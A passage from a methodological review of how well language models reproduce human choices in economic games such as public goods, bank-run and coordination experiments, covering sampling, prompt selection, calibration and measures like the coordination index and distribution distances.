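Teo ran every combination, which gave 360 simulated experiments to compare with published human data. The experiments used two games. In the beauty contest, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens.

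For the public goods game, Teo had choices by 96 people in St. Gallen and simulated 96 players per combination. The main measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, across all possible contributions, between the share of people and the share of simulated players who gave that amount or less. If 30% of people and 70% of simulated players gave 5 tokens or fewer, the distance would be at least 0.4. Teo also used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of tokens by which contributions would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For the beauty contest, Teo had only summaries of the human guesses, so the comparison with simulated guesses was limited to their spread and the numbers they clustered around.

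No combination reproduced the human distribution in the public goods game. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 for every model size. These averages cover all ten rounds, so they partly reflect that the models did not reduce their contributions over time as people did.

Post-training had the largest effect on first-round contributions. Base models contributed less than post-trained models (coefficient −0.120), while a higher temperature raised contributions slightly (0.020). Teo scaled the settings to make these coefficients comparable. But base models received an unfinished sentence to complete, while post-trained models received a direct instruction, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the post-training effect.

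The spread of first-round contributions increased with temperature (0.032) and model size (0.025), but all five settings together explained only 15% of its variation. Wording had no clear effect on average, though competitive wording made larger models contribute less and smaller ones more. Quantisation had no significant effect on average, but in the beauty contest, switching from four-bit to eight-bit changed the 3-billion-parameter model's typical guess from about 0.9 to 44.5.

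Teo interprets the results with level-k theory. In the beauty contest, a level-0 player guesses about 50, a level-1 player responds to that with 33, a level-2 player responds to 33 with 22, and so on. People differ in their level, whereas each model gave only one or two numbers. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which matches none of these levels, so the evidence for the lack of variety is stronger than the evidence for Teo's explanation of it.

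Neither game is a coordination game, which limits how far the results apply to coordination games. In the public goods game, a player who wants to earn the most should contribute nothing, whatever the others do, so a model that post-training has made more cooperative will move away from the equilibrium. In a stag hunt, the same tendency would move it towards one of the two equilibria, so we can't infer from Teo's coefficients how post-training affects stag choices. The finding about temperature should apply more readily, because in any game a higher temperature spreads answers around whatever the model already favours. Even so, the evidence comes from one family of fairly small models released in 2024.

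### Invalid answers

Some answers will be unusable because the model refuses, rambles or names a bank that does not exist. Rajan and Ruaño count every invalid answer as a decision to stay, which they acknowledge biases their simulation towards staying. In a version of Teo's public goods game where players could punish each other, the software recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment.

Dong and colleagues dropped invalid answers instead, as did Polachek and colleagues. This is harmless only if the missing answers would have resembled the rest. At the lowest stake, Polachek and colleagues got 367 valid answers out of 400 from GPT-4, of which 31, or 8.4%, were cooperative. The share would have been 16% if all 33 missing answers had been cooperative and 7.8% if none had been. Reporting these limits for each treatment lets readers judge how much the missing answers matter.

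### Draws and subjects

If a model chooses an option with a probability of one half, the option's share of n draws has a standard error of √(0.25/n). That is 5 percentage points for 100 draws and 1.6 for 1,000. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) checked its sample size by resampling answers from an earlier run and calculating how the standard error fell as the sample grew. This check assumed that answers to the revised prompt would vary about as much as before.

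Drawing more choices from the model soon adds little precision to the comparison with people. The two-bank experiment has about 190 subjects per risk level, so with n draws the gap between the model's share and the human share has a standard error of about √(0.25/n + 0.25/190). This is 5.1 percentage points with 190 draws and 4.0 with 1,000. Even with unlimited draws, it would still be 3.6 points because of the size of the human sample.

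A thousand draws from one prompt are all affected by that prompt's quirks. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to base their sample size on the number of distinct prompts or separate runs rather than the number of answers. Suppose that the share of waiting answers varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. A thousand draws from one wording give that wording's share to within a point or two, but their standard error as an estimate of the average over all reasonable wordings is about 10 points. Drawing the same total from twenty wordings, fifty from each, reduces that standard error to about 2.7 points.

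Even with more wordings, additional draws are not equivalent to additional students, because every draw comes from the same model. If that model withdraws too rarely, more draws will not correct the error. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains that if a model's bias is at least as large as the effect a researcher is looking for, the researcher can't detect the effect reliably even with an infinite sample. In the two-bank experiment, withdrawals rose by about 13 points between low and high risk. A model that underestimates this rise by that much will show no rise, and a larger sample will make the wrong result look more certain.

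### Fixing the settings before the comparison

Ten decisions about the prompt and sampling, with two options each, allow 1,024 versions of the same test. A researcher who tries many of them and reports the one that best matches the human choices may have found that match by chance.

Cummins shows how easily this can happen. He simulated 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires, using 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, personal details and question format. The people's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. With everything else unchanged, the same model gave −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

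Cummins also split the human sample randomly into two halves, 1,000 times, and compared how well the simulations and one half of the people predicted the correlation in the other half. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one combination predicted the correlation better than the real people did, although on average fewer than half of the combinations did. Combinations that ranked individuals more accurately on one of the two questionnaires tended to do worse at predicting the correlation between them.

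Researchers should write down the prompt, its paraphrases, the model version, the sampling settings and the rule for invalid answers before looking at the human data. They should also specify which comparisons they will use to judge the model against the human choices. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends choosing one or a few, with a statistical correction if there are several. For the two-bank game, the natural choice is the rise in withdrawals from low to high risk, because the human evidence is strongest there.

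The researcher can still revise the prompt until the model passes the quiz and gives few invalid answers, since neither check uses the subjects' choices. Rajan and Ruaño, however, compared prompts with and without worked examples against the human data, and kept the zero-shot version partly because the examples made the fit worse. They had other good reasons for preferring it, but the match they report is for a prompt chosen partly for its fit to the same data.

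## Checking whether choices respond to incentives as people's do

When incentives change, an untuned model's choices should at least move in the same direction as people's. If people withdraw more often when a bank becomes more fragile, the model should too. A model can pass this test even if it withdraws much more or less often than people do. In a coordination game, the right direction is not always obvious, because a player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

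### Rajan and Ruaño's check

Rajan and Ruaño tested gpt-4.1-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the two-bank game at each of the three risk levels. The prompt described how the banks' payoffs differed and how each depositor's result depended on the others' choices, and included no worked examples. They sampled answers repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, counted how often the model waited in or withdrew from each bank, and compared these frequencies with the human subjects' first-round choices.

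Under low and medium risk, the model mostly waited. As risk rose, its choices shifted towards the Square Bank, the safer of the two banks. It also withdrew substantially more often, mainly under high risk. Rajan and Ruaño say both changes reproduce the pattern in the experiment, though they add that the model chose unusual or inferior options less often than people did.

They want the check to show that the model behaves reasonably enough to serve as a baseline behavioural prior in their simulation. They write that it "is not a claim of broad external validity", so they do not expect it to settle how the model would behave in other games or settings. At the end of the paper, they call the validation provisional and ask for more experiments to test the model against.

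The evidence is thin. A chart shows the comparison, but the paper links to no code, and its text gives no shares for the model, no number of draws and no measure of the distance between the two distributions. Readers could have redone the check with twelve percentages and the number of draws. Finding the human data also takes some work, because the reference list gives the experiment the wrong title and misnames two of its three authors. Readers can identify it only by its Round and Square Banks. They can compare what Rajan and Ruaño say about direction with the human data, but they can't calculate how close the match is.

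### What the human subjects did

The human data support the claim about withdrawals, which rose from 8% under low risk to 21% under high risk. The rise was more gradual than Rajan and Ruaño describe, since more than a third of it came between low and medium risk. But that first increase is small enough to be chance, so a model that responded only to high risk would not clearly contradict the data.

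The claim about the safer bank has less support, because the subjects divided between the banks in much the same way at every risk level. Arifovic and colleagues report results for six treatments, counting the two kinds of feedback separately, and in each one between 43% and 55% of subjects chose the riskier Round Bank. The share who waited in the Square Bank actually fell, because more of its depositors withdrew.

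The experiment can't rule out a small shift. Between low and high risk, the Square Bank's share rose by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 11. A 5-point rise in the model's share would be consistent with the human data but a 30-point rise would not, and Rajan and Ruaño do not say which is closer to the truth.

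The later rounds don't support the claim either. Arifovic and colleagues ran a regression on all fifty rounds, controlling for how many depositors had withdrawn in the previous round. High risk multiplied the odds of withdrawing, relative to waiting in the Round Bank, by about 27 at either bank. It had no significant effect on the odds of waiting in the Square Bank.

### Why moving to the safer bank looks sensible

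Suppose that a depositor expects the same share of people, f, to withdraw from both banks. Waiting in the two banks then pays the same when

R₁(1 − f/L₁) = R₂(1 − f/L₂),

where 1 stands for the Round Bank and 2 for the Square Bank. R is what an invested point grows to, and L is what it fetches if the bank sells early. Solving for f gives

f = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁/L₁ − R₂/L₂).

Below this value the Round Bank pays more, and above it the Square Bank does. If f is high enough, withdrawing from the Square Bank is better still. The best choice therefore depends on the share of withdrawals that the depositor expects:

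| Risk level | Wait in Round Bank | Wait in Square Bank | Withdraw from Square Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 8.9% | 8.9% to 61.5% | above 61.5% |
| Medium | below 4.5% | 4.5% to 27.6% | above 27.6% |
| High | below 2.0% | 2.0% to 13.5% | above 13.5% |

A depositor who expects 7% to withdraw should wait in the Round Bank under low risk but in the Square Bank under medium and high risk. One who expects 20% should wait in the Square Bank under low and medium risk and withdraw from it under high risk. If expectations vary among depositors but don't change with the risk level, raising the risk will move some depositors to the Square Bank and make others withdraw. Rajan and Ruaño report both changes in the model's choices.

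However, people withdrew mainly from the Square Bank, and this changes which choice earns the most points. If each of the other eleven players chooses independently, with the probabilities implied by the human first-round shares, waiting in the Round Bank earns on average 184 points under low risk, 147 under medium risk and 125 under high risk. Waiting in the Square Bank earns on average 120, 120 and 42, and withdrawing never earns more than 75. Against these people, waiting in the Round Bank was therefore the best choice at every risk level, even though moving to the Square Bank seemed prudent.

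Subjects in the first round could not know those probabilities, so the calculation does not show that they reasoned their way to the right answer, but it shows that "responding to incentives" can mean several things in a coordination game. In the game's only pure-strategy equilibrium, everyone waits in the Round Bank whatever the risk level, so neither bank choice nor withdrawals should change. A depositor who expects equal withdrawal rates has reason to change both, but the human subjects changed only their withdrawals.

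Part of the model's shift could also arise because it rarely chooses inferior options. Between low and high risk, the share of people who waited in the Round Bank fell by 5 points, while the share who withdrew from it rose by 4, so the bank's total hardly changed. A model that matched the fall in waiting but never withdrew from the Round Bank would choose the Square Bank the rest of the time, and the Square Bank's share would rise from 52% to 58%. Testing this explanation would require the model's shares for all four options at each risk level.

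### The prompts with worked examples

The worked examples that worsened Rajan and Ruaño's fit were stylised cases of low, medium and high risk. Rajan and Ruaño report that the examples anchored the model's answers and made them less sensitive to the risk level, but they don't print the examples or the resulting shares. Their introduction describes the result as evidence that attempts at tuning make the model less realistic. However, they only added examples to the prompt and did not train the model, so the result doesn't show whether training on human choices would help.

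A weaker response to risk can be closer to people's behaviour. People's choice of bank hardly changed, so examples that reduced the model's shift towards the Square Bank would have made its choice of bank more accurate. But people's withdrawals did rise, so the same examples could have made the model's withdrawals less accurate by reducing their rise. Rajan and Ruaño do not report the two effects separately. They favour the zero-shot prompt partly because it produces the "intended incentive-consistent comparative statics", which suggests that they judged the prompts at least partly on whether the model's responses made economic sense.

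### A comparison across 121 games

A single experiment with three risk levels gives limited evidence about the direction in which choices shift with incentives. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of payoffs. Its human data come from an experiment at a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014, where more than 500 visitors played two-player games on tablets. Each game lasted one round against a random opponent, and players learned the other's choice only after both had decided.

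If both players cooperated, each got 10 points, and if both defected, each got 5. A player who cooperated alone got S, which ranged from 0 to 10 across games, and a player who defected alone got T, which ranged from 5 to 15. This makes 121 games. In 25 of them, S is below 5 and T is below 10, which makes the game a stag hunt where cooperating corresponds to hunting the stag. Another 25 are prisoner's dilemmas, and 25 are harmony games, in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Another 25 are snowdrift games, in which a player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The remaining 21 lie on the boundaries between types.

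Cera Palatsi and colleagues ran each game 20 times with three small open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They compared the models' cooperation rates with people's and with an equilibrium prediction. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of cooperation rates, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line. The typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference between the two sets.

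| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical gap from people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points | 0.60 |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points | 1 |

Llama's choices were closer to people's than the other models' choices or the equilibrium prediction were. Some of the 18-point gap between Llama and people is sampling noise, because with 20 runs the cooperation rate in a single game can have a standard error of up to 11 points. Qwen mostly followed the equilibrium. Mistral cooperated much more when T was 10 or lower, which is what an optimist who always expected the other player to cooperate would do.

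The results are weaker evidence about stag hunts than the size of the grid suggests. Cera Palatsi and colleagues give no separate score for the 25 stag hunts, which make up only a fifth of the games. The two clearest features of Llama's behaviour were high cooperation when S was at least as large as T and low cooperation when T was above 10. Neither condition occurs in a stag hunt, where S is below 5 and T is between 5 and 9. A model could therefore reproduce both features and have a high overall correlation while choosing stag far too often or too rarely.

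The equilibrium column also needs careful reading, because a stag hunt has two stable equilibria and the prediction depends on how one is chosen. Cera Palatsi and colleagues simulated a population in which half the players cooperate at first and the more profitable choice gradually spreads. In a stag hunt, this leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. The prediction is therefore full cooperation in ten of the 25 stag hunts, full defection in ten and an even split in five. A model that always cooperated would be playing an equilibrium strategy in all 25, but would look far from equilibrium in the ten where the prediction is full defection.

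### What "calibrated" means in that comparison

Cera Palatsi and colleagues conclude that "appropriately calibrated" models can replicate human patterns. They calibrated the three models by rewriting the prompt and filtering the answers. They did not train any of them, so all three are untuned in the sense used here.

The researchers began with the original instructions, but the models chatted instead of comparing payoffs. The researchers then removed the background information, stressed that the game had only one round and replaced terms such as "opponent" and "cooperate" with neutral wording. They also told the models that beating the other player earned no reward, because the models had often defected to win even when doing so lowered their own score. After each change, the researchers ran the games again, looked for systematic errors and revised the prompt.

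The way they collected answers mattered just as much. When they asked Llama for a one-word answer, its cooperation looked almost random across the grid. Some structure appeared when they let it write a long answer and had Qwen extract the choice. Next they added instructions to group and compare the four possible outcomes. Finally, they had Qwen reject any answer with faulty arithmetic or logic, and replayed the game until an answer passed. Llama's pattern closely resembled the human one only after this last step. When no answer could pass, they switched the filter off, which affected at most a quarter of the answers in any game.

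For the last two steps, they chose the versions that produced the most cooperation in games where S was at least as large as T, reasoning that cooperating is the only sensible choice there. People also cooperated most visibly in these 21 games, which count towards the final score. Part of the match with human choices therefore comes from the calibration, even though the versions were chosen for sensible play and not for their fit to the human data. None of the 21 games is a stag hunt, so the selection doesn't show that the prompt and filter suit coordination games. The six worked examples of good and bad reasoning in the filter's prompt don't include a stag hunt either.

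The filter also made the model play again when it misread the payoffs, whereas festival visitors who misread them stayed in the data. This is defensible if the aim is to remove errors that no person would make. But some human choices are mistakes too, so removing mistakes could make a model's choices less like people's. In this case the filter moved Llama closer to people, which is a useful finding about that model and filter.

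For a stricter test, Cera Palatsi and colleagues used the same set-up to predict cooperation in 320 further games, with S and T ranging from 0 to 20, and registered the design of a human experiment to check the predictions. Human results could not have influenced the prompt, because nobody had yet run those games with people.

### Twenty-five models without human subjects

Those three models are small and old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 38 games. Two of the games are the stag hunt introduced earlier and a riskier version in which choosing stag is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 75% likely to choose it too. Two more are versions of the battle of the sexes, in which players want to choose the same option but disagree about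 which. They get 10 and 7 if they both choose one option, 7 and 10 if they both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ.

The study reports that models differ little in coordination. Their coordination rate, the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. But two players who choose at random between two options match half the time. Two models also match every time whether both always hunt hare or both always hunt stag, so the rate can't show which equilibrium they chose. The rate also averages over six games, including matching pennies, where a high rate doesn't indicate successful coordination because one player wins by matching and the other by not matching.

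The study had no human subjects, and the human averages it includes from earlier research cover cooperation, bargaining and trust, but not coordination. Most games lasted ten rounds against the same player, with the full history in the prompt, so the models' averages mix first choices with reactions to earlier rounds. The round-by-round data are public, so a researcher could extract the first-round stag choices. A fair comparison would still need data from people who had faced the same payoffs and expected to play the same partner ten times.

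Comparing average cooperation rates can easily mislead when the averages come from different games. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 38.5% of the time across ten different games, including contributing to a common pot and deciding whether to visit a crowded bar, and nearly all of the games lasted several rounds. The similar figure for people, about 37%, comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

Rajan and Ruaño's check applies to gpt-4.1-mini, and a researcher who switches to a newer model would need to run it again, because the cooperation results differ widely between models. GPT-4.1 Nano, from the same generation as GPT-4.1 Mini, cooperated 15.1% of the time. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These models all played each other under the same design,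 so differences in opponents are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The largest models are harder to compare with them, because they played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. The study does not report stag choices separately, so we can't tell whether they varied as much as cooperation did.

### Telling a sensible response from a human one

In the 121-game comparison, the equilibrium prediction had a correlation of 0.78 with human cooperation. A program that only computed equilibria would therefore appear to match people fairly well. Qwen's correlation with people was 0.79, almost exactly what such a program would achieve. Its cooperation rates were somewhat closer to people's than the equilibrium rates were, but its ranking of the games was hardly any closer. Llama's correlation of 0.89 is better evidence of resemblance because it exceeds what equilibrium play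 would achieve.

A rule that always chooses the risk-dominant option has the same problem in the four stag hunts by Dal Bó and colleagues whose shares appeared earlier. The rule never chooses stag in the first two games and always chooses it in the other two, while the share of people choosing stag in the first round rose from 40% to 84% across the four games. The correlation between the rule's choices and the human shares is 0.97, but the rule misses those shares by 32 percentage points on average. It correctly predicts that people choose stag more often when it is less risky, but exaggerates how strongly they respond.

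To guard against this, a researcher can work out what a sensible player would do before looking at the model's answers, then give most weight to the comparisons in which people did something else. In the two-bank game, a rise in withdrawals is weak evidence that a model resembles people, since the payoffs alone could produce it. The evidence would be stronger if the model's withdrawals rose while its choice of bank stayed the same, and stronger still if it withdrew mainly from the Square Bank, as people did.

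How much a mismatch matters depends on what the model is used for. Rajan and Ruaño's simulated depositors decide only whether to withdraw or stay, so the model's unsupported shift between banks need not affect them directly. The shift would matter a great deal in a simulation where depositors could move their money to a safer bank, because the model might predict an orderly move to safety where people would stay or withdraw.

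It also helps to test the response that the simulation is meant to study. *Bank Run, Interrupted* simulates depositors who see a viral post about a bank in trouble and then receive different messages from the bank. It gives the language model demographic profiles, so it does not test an untuned model without assigned characters. But it compares the model's responses with human benchmarks before varying the tone, strength and content of the messages within the range that the comparison covered. A bank-run simulation built on the two-bank experiment has no such benchmark for depositors' reactions to news or social media, because Arifovic and colleagues' subjects saw neither.

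## Checking whether models pick the same focal points

When payoffs differ, a language model can work out a sensible choice from the numbers in the prompt. In some coordination games it can't, because every successful match pays the same. Suppose two people who can't communicate each choose heads or tails, and win a prize only if they choose the same side. Both ways of matching are equilibria, and neither pays more or carries less risk. Players who ignored the labels "heads" and "tails" could only choose at random, and would match half the time.

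People do better than that because most choose heads. Economists call an option salient if it stands out, and a focal point if people converge on it for that reason. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people trying to name the same number between 1 and 100, who often choose 1, 50 or 100.

Calculating payoffs doesn't help a model in such a game, so it can choose as people do only if it has learned what people find salient. But two copies of one model share the same quirks, so they can match each other without having learned this.

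### The Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments

The human data come from *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), which tested two explanations of how people find focal points. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, players form beliefs about which option others are instinctively drawn to, and choose accordingly. According to team reasoning, players look for the choice that would work best if everyone made it. A player might then choose the odd one out from a list, even if few people like it, because everyone can easily identify it.

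The researchers ran one experiment in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, each with 14 multiple-choice questions and about 50 people. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth 10 points. There were three sets of instructions:

- **Pick:** choose an option; nobody else's choice affects what you earn.
- **Guess:** guess what a randomly assigned partner chooses.
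- **Coordinate:** choose the same option as a partner who is also trying to match you.

Under the pick instruction, people have no reason to match, so their choices serve as a baseline. The other two instructions show how far choices move from that baseline when matching matters. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so people have no single method for a model to imitate.

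### The coordination index

The coordination index is the chance that two randomly chosen players picked the same option. If N people answer a question and m₁ of them choose the first option, m₂ the second and so on, the index is

[m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)].

Suppose that, of 50 people, 30 choose A, 10 choose B, 5 choose C and 5 choose D. The numerator is 30 × 29 + 10 × 9 + 5 × 4 + 5 × 4 = 1,000, and the denominator is 50 × 49 = 2,450. The index is therefore about 0.41, meaning there is a 41% chance that two of these people, drawn at random, chose the same option.

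Matching is easier with fewer options, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options. This normalised index is 1.63 in the example, which means the players match 1.63 times as often as they would by choosing at random. It averages 1 for random choice and can't exceed the number of options, which is 4 here.

### How much models and people coordinate

Aharon and colleagues put the same questions to more than 20 open models, each at its default temperature. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders. Their main comparison pools seven of the larger models: three versions of Llama, two of Qwen and two of GPT-oss, OpenAI's open models.

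Under "pick", the pooled models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Under "guess" and "coordinate", the models stayed competitive in Amsterdam but fell behind people in Nottingham. The study also gives average normalised indices for the Llama and Qwen families separately:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam: Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
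| Amsterdam: Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham: people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham: Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham: Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

Llama scored higher than people under "coordinate" even in Nottingham, so the models' shortfall there depends partly on pooling answers from different model families. If one family always answered "red" and another always "blue", each would match itself every time, but two answers drawn from an even mix of both would match only half the time. A researcher who simulates people with a single model should use that model's own figures, since all the simulated answers will come from it.

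The models coordinated well mainly because their answers were already alike when they had no reason to match. People's choices in the "pick" column were only slightly more concentrated than random ones, but became much more concentrated when people had a reason to match. Their index rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while Qwen's rose by 0.15 in both and Llama's by 0.22 and 0.29. A researcher who looked only at the "coordinate" column could easily miss this difference and conclude that Qwen resembles people, because its scores of 1.92 and 2.14 are very close to the human 1.85 and 2.18.

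Aharon and colleagues describe the models as outperforming people under "pick", but matching earns nothing under that instruction. A high score only means that the models' answers vary less than people's do.

The prompts also differed from the human experiment by telling each model that its partner was "another LLM", whereas the subjects in Amsterdam and Nottingham were paired with people. A model that gave the answer it expected from another language model would be following its instructions, but its answer would be poor evidence about people.

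### More reasoning and a cultural prompt

GPT-oss has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and the higher settings did not clearly improve coordination in either experiment. Aharon and colleagues read the larger model's reasoning and found that longer deliberation produced convoluted arguments that often ended in choosing the first option on the list. Choosing the first option works only if both players see the list in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled it.

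A prompt about culture did raise the scores. Under "coordinate", it told the model that it came from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a human from the same place, and that it should choose what the two of them would like to do or have. In Nottingham, this raised Llama's index from 2.50 to 2.66 and Qwen's from 2.14 to 2.31. In Amsterdam, Qwen's rose from 1.92 to 2.80. The pooled models had trailed people in Nottingham but overtook them with this prompt.

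The same prompt raised Qwen's Amsterdam score under "pick" from 1.77 to 2.98, further from the human score of 1.12, which suggests that the models were not simply becoming more like local people. Some choices were also odd. With the cultural prompt and high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 in a question about years, because Nottingham Forest football club won the league that year. Aharon and colleagues think people would naturally choose 2000. (The list of years they print includes 1987 but not 1978, so it probably contains an error.) The model also chose red from a list of colours because it is the club's colour. Two copies of a model that both base their choices on Nottingham Forest will match each other, even if nobody in the experiment thought of the club.

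### Open-ended questions and closed models

The main study left out models available only through a company's interface, because those models do not show their full reasoning. A later version adds GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but it shows their scores only in a chart, and the numbers are in the accompanying code.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, give figures for several closed models in a similar experiment. They asked 301 people in the United States and 16 models to answer 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. One group of people just picked an answer, another had to match a partner, and a third had to give a different answer from a partner's. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, and its partner was another copy of itself. The percentages below are unnormalised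 coordination indices, because open-ended questions have no fixed number of options.

| | Pick | Match | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Average of 16 models | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 77% | 14% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |

Every model agreed with itself more often than people agreed with one another, under all three instructions. The average model's agreement with itself rose 14 points from picking to matching, close to the 17-point rise among people. But Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 agreed with themselves less often when asked to match than when asked to pick.

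The third group's results help explain the high scores. Someone who wants to differ from a partner should avoid the obvious answers, and people managed this almost every time. The models' reasoning often included the correct strategy, but they still gave the same answer as their copy about a quarter of the time. Pairing different models lowered agreement, but they still picked the same answer 36% of the time when nothing depended on whether they matched.

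Some of the focal points appear only when the models try to match. Among positive numbers, 1 made up 5.8% of the models' answers under "pick" and 78.8% under "match". Among letters, "e" was the fifth most common answer under "pick" but made up half of the answers under "match". It is the most common letter in English text, which makes it a reasonable focal point for players who think about letter frequencies. Ballestero and colleagues conclude that models, like people, can look for an option that stands out instead of repeating the one they would have picked. Models and people can still arrive at different answers this way.

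### Equal scores, different choices

The coordination index ignores which option is which. Take the earlier example of 50 people and add 50 answers from a model whose preferences run the other way:

| Option | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 30 |

Both groups have an index of 0.41, because the same four numbers go into the formula, so the model coordinates with itself as well as people coordinate with each other. But if we draw one person's answer and one model answer at random, the chance that they match is (30 × 5 + 10 × 5 + 5 × 10 + 5 × 30) / (50 × 50), or 16%. This is lower than the 25% chance of a match if both chose at random.

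In one of the Nottingham questions, people converged on Florida, with a normalised index of 2.88. The models converged on Ontario, with an index of 2.86, when Aharon and colleagues used a prompt recommending an option "entirely different from the others".

Another Nottingham question offered five options: win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing and win a trophy. These were only labels, so a pair that matched on "win nothing" still earned the points shown beside it. People's normalised index under "coordinate" was 4.33 out of a possible 5, which means about 93% of them must have chosen the same option, money. With the ordinary prompt, the models most often chose chocolate, and their index was 2.71.

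The prompt recommending an unusual option raised the models' score to 3.25, which Aharon and colleagues describe as a substantial improvement that approaches human performance. However, the models' new favourite was "win nothing", the only option without a prize. This is a logical focal point, but almost nobody in Nottingham could have chosen it. The prompt made the models better at matching each other, but it did not lead them to favour the same option as people.

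Aharon and colleagues also grouped the options by what made them stand out, with help from GPT-5.2. An option could be the only one with some property, the only one without it, central, or extreme. In Nottingham, people's choices were spread over most of these groups, while GPT-oss-120B tended to choose central options. The models sometimes identified properties that few people would notice, such as one year being the only prime number on the list.

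### Matching people with a model

Putting people and a model in the same group is a more direct test. Aharon and colleagues did this with GPT-oss-120B and compared the mixed group's normalised index with that of people alone. With the ordinary prompt, mixing lowered the index under "coordinate" by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The cultural prompt reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.49. These smaller losses are better evidence for the cultural prompt than the higher scores it produced when models played only each other, though people in Nottingham still coordinated better without the model.

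The Nottingham result allows a rough estimate of how often the model would match a person. A fall of 0.87 from the human average of 2.18 leaves 1.31. If the group was half people and half model answers, a random pair consists of two people a quarter of the time, two model answers a quarter of the time and one of each half the time. So

1.31 = ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × (model with model) + ½ × (person with model).

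The model's index with itself can't be much below 1, the value for evenly spread answers. Putting 1 into the equation gives an index of about 1.03 for a person paired with the model, and putting in a higher value gives a lower result. By this estimate, GPT-oss-120B matched people in Nottingham no more often than random choice would have, even though people matched each other more than twice as often.

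The chance of matching a person is highest for a model that always gives the most popular answer, so it still does not measure human likeness. In the first round of the low-risk two-bank game, a model that always waited in the Round Bank would match a randomly chosen subject 48% of the time, while a model that chose each option exactly as often as the subjects did would match one only 43% of the time.

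The coordination index would be misleading here too. If a model's shares for waiting and withdrawing were the reverse of the human shares, its index would equal the human one, although 92% of its depositors would withdraw. To find out whether a model chooses as people do, a researcher has to compare the share choosing each option and decide how large a difference between the two distributions to accept.

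## Measuring the spread of choices

Researchers can compare the human and model shares option by option, but they usually also want a single number for the gap. The common measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Three imaginary models in the low-risk treatment of the two-bank experiment illustrate this. The first always waits in the Round Bank. The second never withdraws, and chooses between the banks in the same proportions as the subjects who waited. The third chooses each of the four options with equal probability.

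| | People | Always waits in Round | Never withdraws | Picks evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, wait | 47.6% | 100% | 51.7% | 25% |
| Square, wait | 44.4% | 0% | 48.3% | 25% |
| Square, withdraw | 6.9% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Round, withdraw | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| **Total variation distance from people** | 0 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| **KL divergence from people, in bits** | 0 | 3.17 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
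| **Entropy, in bits** | 1.36 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| **"Turing test" win rate** | 29% | 52% | 31% | 15% |

### Distances between two distributions

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For the model that picks evenly, the differences are 22.6, 19.4, 18.1 and 23.9 percentage points. Half their sum is 42 points, so the distance is 0.42. A researcher would have to change at least 42% of the model's answers to reproduce the human shares.

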